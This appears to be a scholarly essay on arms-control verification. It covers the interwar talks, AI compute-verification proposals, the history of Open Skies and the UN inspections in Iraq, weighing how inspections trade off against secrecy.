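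Talks on armies and air forces produced nothing. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have told whether this was happening. Allied officials had supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and even the French admitted that this had worked. But Britain would not accept similar inspections at home because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the minister in charge of the navy worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". If inspections had revealed the shortage, France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

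The contrast supports the model, but ease of inspection was not the only difference. France wanted Germany to remain weaker on land, which Germany had little reason to accept, however good the inspectors were. Britain's motive shows that a state may refuse inspectors because it is weaker than others think. Khrushchev, who had four ICBMs in 1960, had the same reason, and so would a government that had exaggerated its progress in AI.

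Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the Cold War and in Iraq, which obstructed inspectors partly to protect Saddam Hussein from American plots. These arms races and the interwar one account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The stakes may therefore be large, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

They also suggest that the interwar powers could have avoided inspections on land by banning the production of all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Such a ban would have been easy to check from outside, but the cost to their economies would have been enormous.

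### The arms control dead zone

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) stress two properties that make the trade-off worse for some technologies than for others. One is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, because inspectors of a widely used technology will also learn about much else. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and the next table gives some of their examples.

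| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals rely on spying or on restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: the "dead zone" |

In the dead zone, states need intrusive inspections, but those inspections would reveal too much. The only agreement Vaynman and Volpe find in this zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. Anti-satellite weapons show how the problem arises. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, so the Soviet Union wanted any ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan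 administration told Congress that inspections could disclose too much about American military and civilian uses of space. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they argue that an international inspectorate modelled on the one for nuclear energy would fail. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but checking a general-purpose AI model might require access to its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it. They therefore prefer a cartel that would make military AI recognizable.

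Their evidence about past weapons is stronger than their forecast about AI. Only five technologies in their data fall into the dead zone, and they left out technologies such as electricity that merely improve weapons, partly because including them would have made their theory look stronger. They describe AI as this kind of technology, so their forecast goes beyond the cases they studied.

The argument also concerns limits on military AI, which require inspectors to tell military models from civilian ones. A cap on all large training runs would avoid this, just as a ban on all motor vehicles would have avoided the need to tell tanks from trucks. But such a cap would cost the economy more than a limit on military AI alone, and inspections could still reveal secrets, since the same data centre may serve both a chatbot and an intelligence agency.

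### Three inspections or seven

In the model, the temptation to cheat determines the minimum level of monitoring, but real governments have to negotiate it. In 1963, Moscow and Washington argued over whether a test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year. Suppose seismologists recorded 100 unexplained tremors in a year, of which 5 were secret nuclear tests. Inspecting three at random would give a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and inspecting seven would give a 31 per cent chance. Seismologists could not determine which number was enough, because that depended on how much five secret tests would matter. Each extra inspection also carried a risk, because the inspectors might have been spies.

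*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of these disputes, in which she found that whether verification is "adequate" is a political judgment. Technical evidence limits what people can reasonably claim, but it does not determine how much risk they should accept. For example, a country could muffle a nuclear test by conducting it in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed that this would be easy and treated the mere possibility as reason enough to reject a ban. Supporters pointed out how hard it would be to dig the cavity, hide the work and contain the explosion. Both sides had real technical arguments, but those arguments did not settle which standard to apply.

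Coe and Vaynman think domestic politics obstructs arms control only because the trade-off is usually severe. If inspections were safe, they argue, governments could allow enough of them to satisfy their hawks. They underestimate opponents who dislike a treaty for other reasons and can always ask for more inspections, such as the American officials who reject global governance of AI altogether.

According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, governments accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without verification partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Governments would probably demand much stronger verification for an agreement limiting AI, since many of them expect AI to determine which country is strongest.

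### When better analysis makes inspection harder

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that AI could make the trade-off worse. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a certain size. To check the declarations, monitors might want records of chip use, network traffic and power consumption. Even summary figures could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. A government also has to consider what a rival could learn by storing the data and analysing it years later with a better AI system.

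Fear of espionage leads the inspected side to share less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic critics on the inspecting side use that doubt to demand stricter monitoring, which makes the inspected side more afraid of espionage. Better analysis can recover some of the missing evidence of cheating, but it also uncovers more secrets. A more capable monitor could therefore make a deal harder to reach.

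Daley offers this loop as a warning and does not measure its strength. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis moves the states towards the bottom row of the first table only if it reveals secrets faster than it reveals cheating. AI could also improve satellites and other means of watching a rival without its permission. In the example, if A's own intelligence detected 40 per cent of attempts instead of 10, it would pass the 38 per cent floor and A would need no inspectors.

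AI treaties are unlikely to be easy to check from outside. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, satellites and spies would probably reveal the broad scale of a country's data centres, but not reliably show what the chips are computing.

### Answering one question at a time

Engineers hope to avoid the trade-off by designing monitoring that checks a single fact. Negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles similarly chose a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a Soviet factory without revealing the design of other missiles.

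*Verification for International AI Governance* applies this approach to computing under deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training across many small data centres, that better algorithms quickly increase what each chip can do, and that the treaty covers even secret military work.

The design relies on cryptographic commitments. The inspected data centre produces a short string for every piece of data. The string does not reveal the data, but would no longer match it if anyone changed the data. The inspectors keep the strings and can later ask for the data behind some of them. The inspected state then sends that data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. Programs there check, for example, whether a training run exceeded the limit, and only the answer leaves the building. If everything worked, the inspectors would learn almost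 nothing else, and the states would be close to the top row of the first table.

Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce such commitments, as could separate devices attached to the network. The report estimates that engineers might design and install these devices in as little as several months, whereas new features inside chips would take years to spread. In 2025 it judged that rules on data-centre computing were not yet verifiable, but would be after five years of serious effort. It expected verification for AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then.

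Inspections could still expose the location of a country's chips, which an enemy might want to bomb. The report proposes sealing the chips and monitoring devices in containers that their owner could move to undisclosed places. But then the inspectors would have to trust the devices even more.

Baker and colleagues propose combining several methods so that a violator would have to evade all of them. If each of their six layers had a 20 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and the layers failed independently, together they would have a 74 per cent chance. But some failures would probably be linked. For example, a government that can frighten its engineers into silence could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

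### Whether rivals can trust the devices

A monitoring device could contain a hidden flaw that lets its maker spy on the other side or falsify the results. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One of the paper's remedies is for each bloc to make its own security processor and for every device to contain both. If the two processors disagreed, the device would shut down.

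It also recommends testing a random sample of finished devices. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, testing one device in every thousand would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But inspectors would still have to detect the tampering. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya describes malicious changes to a chip's chemical composition that are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. He notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried and failed for three decades to build electronics that both rivals could trust.

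Newer proposals try to rely on such electronics as little as possible. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting taps on every wire that carries information between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would record fingerprints of all the data, and an auditor could later demand the originals for checking in a protected facility. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes a system that engineers could add to existing data centres. It would repeat a random sample of past computations on trusted machines to see whether the results matched, and wipe the chips' memory to expose hidden data or programs.

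The open-source project *Fides* has produced and tested software for one kind of tap. It reports that a hardware company, Amodo Design, is building prototypes for a system of network taps and repeated computations. Amodo graded 17 engineering tasks that the approach requires and found that most had not started or were not on track.

A comment on an online version of the June paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, recommends starting with inference (the use of finished models). Until engineers can verify training, inspectors would examine models only after they are trained. That is a serious limitation for a treaty meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

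Nobody has yet shown that a complete verification system works against a hostile state. Daley mentions experiments that measured and reduced the information leaked in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it conjecture that a complete system could keep a government's secrets from a determined rival. Taps on known data centres can't detect a hidden one, so inspectors would still depend on satellites, chip records, informants and spies to find it.

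Corollary 2 therefore shows what safe inspections could achieve, but engineers have not yet shown that they can make AI inspections safe. Rivals could begin testing inspection equipment together before they agree on any limit. Scientists from rival countries did this for nuclear tests, spending two decades developing methods that later became part of the verification system for a comprehensive test ban.

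## Open Skies, from the Soviet refusal of 1955 to the treaty's collapse

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower offered to let Soviet aircraft photograph the United States if American aircraft could photograph the Soviet Union. Khrushchev rejected the idea less than two hours later. In 1992 Russia and the United States signed a treaty that allowed such flights, and both have since left it. The idea stayed much the same while relations improved and then worsened, so its history helps to show whether openness can reduce tension between rivals or is possible only after tension has eased.

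### What Eisenhower offered

The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* reproduces Eisenhower's speech. To prevent a surprise nuclear attack, he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft take "all the pictures you choose". He proposed no limit on any weapon, and admitted that his government knew of no inspection method that could make certain a country had eliminated its nuclear weapons. Arms reductions would come after the two sides had proved that an inspection system worked. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, had just called for reductions to begin, with a ceiling of 1 to 1.5 million troops each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China.

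The idea came from a panel of American advisers that had met at Quantico, Virginia, in June. Eisenhower's inner circle kept it secret from the British, the French and most of the American delegation.

Eisenhower's officials hoped for different things from Open Skies. A week after the speech, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said that the plan could prevent nuclear war by making a surprise attack impossible, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, thought states would be less afraid if they knew where enemy forces were. The intelligence agencies saw a new source of information. A task force on the offer noted that inspection might in time cover "essential information on Soviet developments and capabilities", according to its papers in the file released as the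 CIA's *Glossary of Intelligence Terms* (1955).

By October Dulles was describing the offer differently. He told the National Security Council (1955) that it was mainly a way to change the atmosphere of the world, and that it had put the Russians "on the hook". Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, had suggested a trial in a strip of territory 100 or 200 miles wide. Dulles feared that the Soviets would accept the strip to avoid the rest. Stassen replied that the trial might instead draw them into accepting the whole plan, but Dulles did not want to make the offer easier to accept while their refusal was embarrassing them.

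Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, because it expected the Soviets to refuse. Eisenhower's offer was probably more sincere. He recalled looking Khrushchev in the eye at the July meeting and saying, "Take me up on my proposal."

### Khrushchev's objections

The two men had first discussed the offer at a buffet after the session. Bohlen, the American ambassador to Moscow, took notes, and his *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) describes the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would only confirm the fragmentary information that each side's intelligence services already had, and would leave armaments as they were or even allow them to grow. Eisenhower remarked to Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that he would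 have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said this was true only in wartime.

Both of Khrushchev's objections had some merit. The task force's papers show that American intelligence officers intended to use the flights to learn about Soviet capabilities, and the offer did not require anyone to give up any bombers.

This matches a result in the appendix to Coe and Vaynman's paper on arms control. In their model, a state with no deal to limit its arms stays closed even when its rival already assumes it is arming, because opening up would only weaken it in a conflict and the rival would then offer it worse terms. Khrushchev later took this reasoning further. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Files*, he insisted that inspection wait until disarmament was complete, after which he would accept any kind of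 control.

### An equal exchange of unequal things

The offer was formally reciprocal, but the Soviet Union would have given up much more information than it gained. Suppose each country had 100 important military sites, and the Soviets had already located 90 of the American ones from newspapers, maps and congressional hearings, while the Americans had located only 20 of the Soviet ones. In a full exchange, the Americans would learn the locations of 80 more sites and the Soviets 10.

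The American advantage was smaller in some fields. Coe and Vaynman recount that in a 1951 paper, *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments*, the CIA expected the United States to gain more general knowledge from inspections, because Soviet society was closed, but expected the Soviets to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research. Eisenhower's plan avoided this problem by excluding nuclear weapon designs.

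Secrecy was also worth more to the Soviet Union because the Soviet Union was the weaker side. Suppose a government would gain 10 by attacking a weak rival and lose 30 by attacking a strong one. It would attack only if it thought the rival was more than 75 per cent likely to be weak. A weak state is therefore safe as long as its enemy thinks there is at least a 25 per cent chance that it is strong, and accurate photographs would remove that protection by revealing its weakness.

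Sergei Khrushchev, in *Nikita Khrushchev's son remembers a great turning point of the Cold War*, says that his father's real motive for refusing was to hide Soviet weakness. His father worried that Western leaders who discovered it might decide to attack with nuclear weapons. Western governments suspected instead that the Soviet Union was hiding something very dangerous. A strong state might also have refused, since the photographs would have shown an enemy where to aim, so the refusal was poor evidence of either strength or weakness.

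The United States could have tried to compensate the Soviet Union for the unequal exchange. Eisenhower told Khrushchev that he would accept the Soviet plan for inspectors at ports and airports if Khrushchev accepted the flights. By Eisenhower's account, Khrushchev made no reply and "ran out". In October Dulles still thought a deal would require accepting the Soviet plan, but Wilson pointed out that the Pentagon wanted ground inspections anyway, so the Americans were offering more inspection in return for inspection. A limit on American bombers, which could already reach Soviet cities, might have interested Khrushchev more, but Eisenhower wanted to prove the inspection system first.

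### Taking the photographs anyway

The refusal kept American cameras out of Soviet skies for less than a year. Eisenhower had already authorized thirty high-performance aircraft in November 1954 as another way to get the photographs, according to the Office of the Historian. These became the U-2, which flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. After a second Geneva conference in late 1955 failed to soften the Soviet position, a CIA paper recommended civilian crews, because an identifiable act of military aggression would carry "serious political penalties". Early in 1956 the Air Force also released hundreds of camera-carrying balloons to drift across the Soviet Union, but recovered only a small fraction of them.

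The first U-2 crossed into Soviet airspace on 4 July 1956. Soviet radar tracked it, and Moscow protested but could not stop it. Over the next four years U-2s made about two dozen flights over the Soviet Union, and the early ones found far fewer heavy bombers than the Americans had feared. Sergei Khrushchev recalls that after the first flight his father felt the Americans must be "chortling over our impotence".

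After Khrushchev refused mutual overflights, the Americans photographed his country anyway and he got nothing in return. The strike he feared never came, even after satellites exposed his weakness in missiles in 1961. He may have overestimated the danger of openness, although he could not have known this in 1955. The U-2s also photographed too little to expose everything, so Khrushchev could still bluff about his missiles, as his aide Oleg Troyanovsky recalled in an interview published by the National Security Archive. When Senator Hubert Humphrey said he came from Minneapolis, Khrushchev circled the city on a map and said he must not forget to spare it.

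Eisenhower had hoped that openness would reassure both sides. Spying was a poor substitute in this respect, because secret flights reassured only the Americans and humiliated the Soviets. In May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2, and the dispute wrecked a summit in Paris two weeks later.

### How the treaty worked

President George H. W. Bush revived the proposal in May 1989. Soviet leaders by then feared inspection much less. Coe and Vaynman describe a Politburo meeting in August 1986 at which Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, warned that inspectors would find Soviet divisions in Europe weak and disorganized and "see all that shame". The political leaders outvoted him. Khrushchev had also worried about exposing weakness, but Mikhail Gorbachev's government no longer thought the West would exploit it in a war. Satellites had also been photographing Soviet territory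 for 25 years, so aircraft would reveal less than they would have in 1955.

Members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992. It took effect only in January 2002, after Russia and Belarus had ratified it.

| | 1955 offer | 1992 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | The United States and the Soviet Union | 34 states by 2020 |
| **Military blueprints** | Full exchange | None |
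| **Photographs** | As many as each side wanted | Annual quotas and a limit on sharpness |
| **Who received them** | The country that took them | Any member that asked for copies |
| **Limits on weapons** | None | None |

A state that wanted to fly over another had to give at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival and then submit a route. The host could object to the route on grounds of air safety, but not to protect military secrets. The host could also put its own officials on board and require the visitors to use one of its aircraft. The cameras could show details no smaller than 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck but not to reveal much about the tank's design. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus together.

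Members had flown more than 1,500 missions by 2020. The United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States, and both had excellent satellites. The shared photographs were most useful to countries without satellites, such as the Baltic states. The photographs were unclassified, and the country in them had the same copies, so they were harder to dismiss as forgeries. In December 2018, after Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near Crimea, the United States and several allies flew over Ukraine to show support. The flight was valuable partly because it was public, unlike a spy satellite's pass.

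### Two withdrawals

The disputes that damaged the treaty began with restrictions on flights over particular territories. In 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres, saying that a long Polish flight had disrupted civilian air traffic. The United States considered this a violation and responded by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii.

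The Georgian dispute was about who owned the land, so better cameras or more flights could not have settled it. The treaty barred flights within 10 kilometres of the border of a non-member state. After its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia recognized the breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent and applied the rule to their borders. Georgia could not accept this without appearing to concede the territory, and it stopped allowing Russian flights.

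In May 2020 the Trump administration gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the treaty. It cited both disputes and accused Russia of using the photographs to choose targets for precision weapons in the United States and Europe. Khrushchev had made a similar complaint about American espionage in 1955. France, Germany and other European members regretted the decision, but the withdrawal took effect on 22 November.

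Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass photographs of its territory to the United States, but it did not get the assurances it wanted. In May 2021 the Biden administration told Moscow that it would not rejoin, and Russia left on 18 December. The treaty remains in force, but it no longer includes the United States or Russia, whose rivalry inspired it.

American opponents of the treaty argued that satellites had made it redundant because they took sharper pictures, needed no permission and gave the Russians no chance to hide equipment first. The American observation aircraft were also old and expensive to replace. Supporters answered that aircraft could fly below clouds, that allies depended on the photographs, and that flights brought military crews from both sides together.

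Commercial satellites have since weakened the supporters' case, because companies now sell detailed images to almost anyone. Such images showed the Russian buildup around Ukraine in the winter of 2021–22, after both Russia and the United States had left the treaty. The argument about allies was therefore stronger in 2002 than in 2020. But companies take these images without the cooperation of the country photographed, so the images cannot replace the regular contact or the agreed copies that the treaty provided.

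### Goodwill, domestic politics and AI monitoring

The history of Open Skies partly supports the view that transparency works only between states that already want it. Khrushchev refused during a bitter rivalry, Russia signed after the rivalry had ended, and the treaty decayed as relations worsened. Goodwill may have been necessary to start the flights, but they continued for years after most of it had gone. Russia and the United States kept flying over each other after the war in Georgia and after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

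The treaty may also have been signed in 1992 because secrecy had become less valuable. Both superpowers could already see most of what the aircraft would photograph, so they gave up little by allowing the flights. Because relations improved at around the same time, the case doesn't establish which change mattered more. The Politburo's vote suggests that politics was a large part of the reason, since Akhromeev still thought the weaknesses that embarrassed him were worth hiding.

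On the opposing reading, the treaty was useful for almost two decades and domestic politics destroyed it. In *No Losers*, George Perkovich credits it and several other abandoned treaties with making East-West competition more stable and predictable. He blames the decline of arms control partly on domestic politics that punish compromise. The American withdrawal fits this account well. Trump's first defense secretary, James Mattis, had supported staying in, and the administration ignored a law that required it to notify Congress 120 days before giving notice. But Biden, who had criticized the withdrawal as a candidate, did not reverse it, and his administration cited Russian violations. Hostility between the two countries had helped make the treaty hard to defend at home.

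The treaty's usefulness is also hard to measure. No one can point to a war it prevented, and it set no limits on weapons, so its record is not evidence that openness slows an arms race.

If transparency depends on goodwill, an American offer to open AI data centres to Chinese inspectors in return for the same access would probably fail today. China's refusal would reveal little, because the country might be hiding an unexpected lead, a weakness or smuggled chips. Inspections would also expose the two sides to unequal losses, which would differ from those in 1955. American companies have the most capable models, so they might lose more technical secrets, while China might reveal how much it depends on foreign chips. A proposal would have to compensate each side for what it gave up, which identical rules would not do. If Washington mainly wanted to embarrass Beijing, it would have no reason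 to design such a proposal.

If the treaty was useful despite poor relations, the two governments could start with modest steps, such as regular visits to a few declared data centres and a fixed list of permitted measurements. Dulles's objection to Stassen's strip would apply, since each government could open only its least interesting building. But a limited trial would at least create procedures and contacts that might survive a later crisis, as the Open Skies flights continued after the crisis of 2014.

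Such an arrangement might also be harder to dismiss as redundant. Satellites could photograph almost everything that an Open Skies aircraft could, but they cannot show what the chips inside a data centre are computing. If inspectors could find this out, each government would have a reason to keep the agreement, because it could not easily get the information elsewhere, but it would also have more to lose by letting inspectors in.

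## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: inspections, disarmament and war

After losing the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq had to accept inspections far more intrusive than the flights Khrushchev had refused. By 1996 it had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. The United States still concluded in 2002 that the programmes were continuing, and invaded in March 2003. Skeptics can cite Iraq as a case where verification failed to reassure a rival even though the inspected state had disarmed. Supporters of inspections cite it too, because the inspectors had destroyed large stocks of weapons and were finding no hidden stockpiles when the war began.

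### Inspections from 1991 to 1998

In Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991, summarized in UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, declare what it had within 15 days, and accept long-term monitoring. The resolution linked the lifting of economic sanctions to disarmament and, as the Arms Control Association notes, put the burden of proof on Iraq. UNSCOM, a new UN commission, handled missiles and chemical and biological weapons, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear programme.

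In its first declaration, Iraq listed some chemical weapons and 53 missiles but denied having a biological weapons programme. In June, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from vehicles carrying equipment for enriching uranium. That summer Saddam Hussein had most of the undeclared weapons destroyed in secret, along with many of the records. He hoped the inspectors would find nothing and the sanctions would soon end.

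According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the inspectors also destroyed more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tons of chemical agents and over 3,000 tons of ingredients for making more. In July 1995 UNSCOM's evidence forced Iraq to admit that it had produced biological agents, though it still denied putting them into weapons.

On 7 August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the banned weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. He told inspectors and American intelligence officers about biological warheads and a crash programme to build a nuclear bomb before the Gulf War. Eleven days later an Iraqi security officer hinted that the inspectors should visit Kamel's chicken farm, where officials had just locked boxes of weapons documents in a henhouse. In 1996 UNSCOM supervised the destruction of Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory.

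UNSCOM then investigated how Iraq had hidden so much, which required visits to security offices and Saddam's palaces. Iraq obstructed many of these visits and stopped cooperating in August 1998. The inspectors left in mid-December, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. They did not return for almost four years.

### The invasion and the search that followed

The Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply in November 2002, as American forces gathered around the country. Inspections resumed on 27 November under Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who headed UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. In January Blix complained that Iraq still did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. In February the UN ruled that one type of Iraqi missile exceeded the range limit, and Iraq began destroying these missiles in March.

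On 7 March, according to a United Nations summary, Blix told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months, not years, even with active Iraqi help. Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, reported no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The UN withdrew its inspectors on 18 March. The war began the next day, according to Blix (2003), *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*.

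After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of American, British and Australian specialists, searched the country and questioned former officials. The table compares the group's findings, published in *Regime Strategic Intent* and related chapters, with the American intelligence estimate of October 2002. It gives the estimate's claims as reported in the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, a 2005 report by a panel that President George W. Bush appointed.

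| | American estimate, October 2002 | Survey Group's findings, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear** | Programme restarted; a bomb possible by the end of the decade | Programme ended in 1991; the ability to restart it decayed |
| **Chemical** | Production resumed; stocks of up to 500 tons | Undeclared stocks destroyed in 1991; no credible sign of later production |
| **Biological** | Weapons and mobile factories | Weapons apparently destroyed in 1991–92; programme abandoned by 1996 |
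| **Missiles** | Some exceeded the range limit | Correct |

The Survey Group also concluded that Saddam wanted to resume his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. It estimated that Iraq could have produced large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months, and begun an elementary biological programme within weeks or months. But it found no written plan, and inferred Saddam's intention from his occasional remarks and from interviews with former officials, many of whom were prisoners afraid of prosecution. The UN's chief inspector, Demetrius Perricos, objected that Saddam would not have been free to do as he liked after sanctions, because the Security Council had decided on open-ended monitoring (Lawrence Journal-World, *U.N. officials say report ignored plans to monitor Iraqi weapons*).

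### Why disarmament did not produce confidence

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam obstructed inspectors because they endangered his life. The United States was supporting coup plots against him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with the plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and an inspector could have learned how his guards protected him. The same security office was responsible for hiding banned weapons and guarding Saddam. Almost all the obstructed visits were to sites of this kind, and Saddam and his advisers discuss the danger in captured recordings.

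A second account stresses Iraq's past lies. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes in *Cheater's Dilemma* how Iraq had to decide how much to reveal when new admissions made the end of sanctions less likely and continued denial also kept them in place. After Kamel defected, for example, the documents from the chicken farm were a real attempt to come clean, as the CIA later recognized, but at the time they convinced Western analysts that Iraq was very good at deception. Iraq could not easily prove that it had ended its weapons programs, because it had destroyed the records along with the weapons. Saddam also had trouble controlling his own officials. They kept acting as if they had something to hide even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995, according to the Belfer Center's announcement of a talk by Braut-Hegghammer, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*.

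*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of American attempts to coerce Iraq, puts more of the blame on Washington. A threat works only if the target believes that complying will end the punishment. In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up all his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in exchange. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that the Security Council should lift sanctions once Iraq had disarmed. The next year Congress made it American policy to remove Saddam from power. He told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

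By then Saddam also had another way out of the sanctions. Duelfer (2004), in *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD*, estimates that the oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy necessities, helped raise the country's disposable income from $250 million in 1996 to $2.76 billion in 2001. Duelfer, who led the Survey Group's final investigation, thinks Saddam saw more promise in eroding the sanctions than in satisfying the inspectors.

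These accounts are compatible. Suppose Saddam valued an end to sanctions at 10, and valued avoiding the added risk of assassination from opening the palaces at 3. He would gain by opening them only if this had more than a 30 per cent chance of ending the sanctions. Safer inspections would lower that threshold, while a credible American promise to lift the sanctions would raise the chance. If he thought the chance was zero, he would refuse any inspection that carried any risk.

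Coe and Vaynman believe that Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections, and avoided the war, if those inspections had not endangered the regime. This would be true only if the United States had been willing to lift the sanctions and leave Saddam in power. If it preferred removing him to seeing him disarm, the two governments had a conflict of interest that inspections could not have resolved. If it would have accepted disarmament but could not promise to lift the sanctions, they faced a commitment problem. There is some evidence for both. Albright and Congress openly favoured a new government, and Lee Feinstein, a former State Department official, recalled that a hostile Congress would have attacked the administration for loosening sanctions.

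The importance of each cause also changed over time. Until 1995 Iraq had real secrets, including the biological weapons programme, so fear for Saddam's safety cannot explain all its early deception. According to another United Nations summary, Blix told the Security Council in February 2003 that Iraq could have avoided a decade of sanctions by cooperating in 1991. He may have been right, since Albright did not make her statement until 1997. From 1996 to 1998 the danger to Saddam and his loss of hope were both strong reasons to resist. Neither explains why he readmitted inspectors in 2002, when the United States wanted him gone more than ever. *Sanctions with Inspectors* acknowledges that its theory fails here. Saddam most likely readmitted them because he feared an invasion.

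Another common explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. Duelfer reports that Saddam said so after his capture, but warns that he was also trying to shape his place in history. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new support for this explanation in the Iraqi records, and argues that Iraq mainly feared that the United States would punish it for any new admission.

### How finding nothing became evidence of concealment

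In November 1990, American analysts judged that Iraq probably could not build a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, they discovered that it had been much closer. According to the WMD Commission, this humbling experience influenced their work for the next decade. They began with the reasonable suspicion that Iraq still had hidden weapons, but came to require proof that it did not. Some treated contrary evidence as a sign of concealment.

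For example, Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies thought they were for enriching uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a "cover story". The commission wrote that analysts had built a theory "that almost could not be disproved".

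Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how even a careful analyst could remain convinced that Iraq had weapons after a search found none. Suppose the analyst is 90 per cent sure that Iraq has weapons and thinks a search would miss them 80 per cent of the time. The chance that Iraq has weapons and the search misses them is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. The chance that Iraq has none, and the search therefore finds nothing, is 10 per cent. The total chance of finding nothing is 82 per cent, so after one such search the analyst should still be 0.72/0.82, or about 88 per cent, sure that the weapons exist.

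More searches help only if they could find what earlier ones missed. The middle column below assumes each search has an independent 20 per cent chance of finding any weapons. The last column assumes that if Iraq has weapons, there is an even chance it has hidden them where no search can reach.

| Searches that find nothing | Belief if every search has a fresh chance | Belief if some hiding places are out of reach |
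|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 89% |
| 5 | 75% | 86% |
| 10 | 49% | 83% |
| 20 | 9% | 82% |

An analyst who believes in perfect hiding places is therefore still 82 per cent sure after 20 failed searches, and a thousand more searches would barely change that.

Obstruction can raise the belief that Iraq has weapons again. Suppose Iraq keeps inspectors out of a palace after the first search. If the analyst thinks a government with weapons is three times as likely to do this as one without, the belief rises from 88 to 96 per cent. But if Saddam would have protected his palaces whether or not he had weapons, it should stay at 88. The political scientist James Wirtz told Defense Media Network that analysts saw Saddam doing himself serious political harm by impeding inspectors and could not believe that a rational leader would do so without weapons to hide. A 2006 CIA review, obtained by the National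 Security Archive (2012), faulted analysts for failing to look at such behaviour "through an Iraqi prism".

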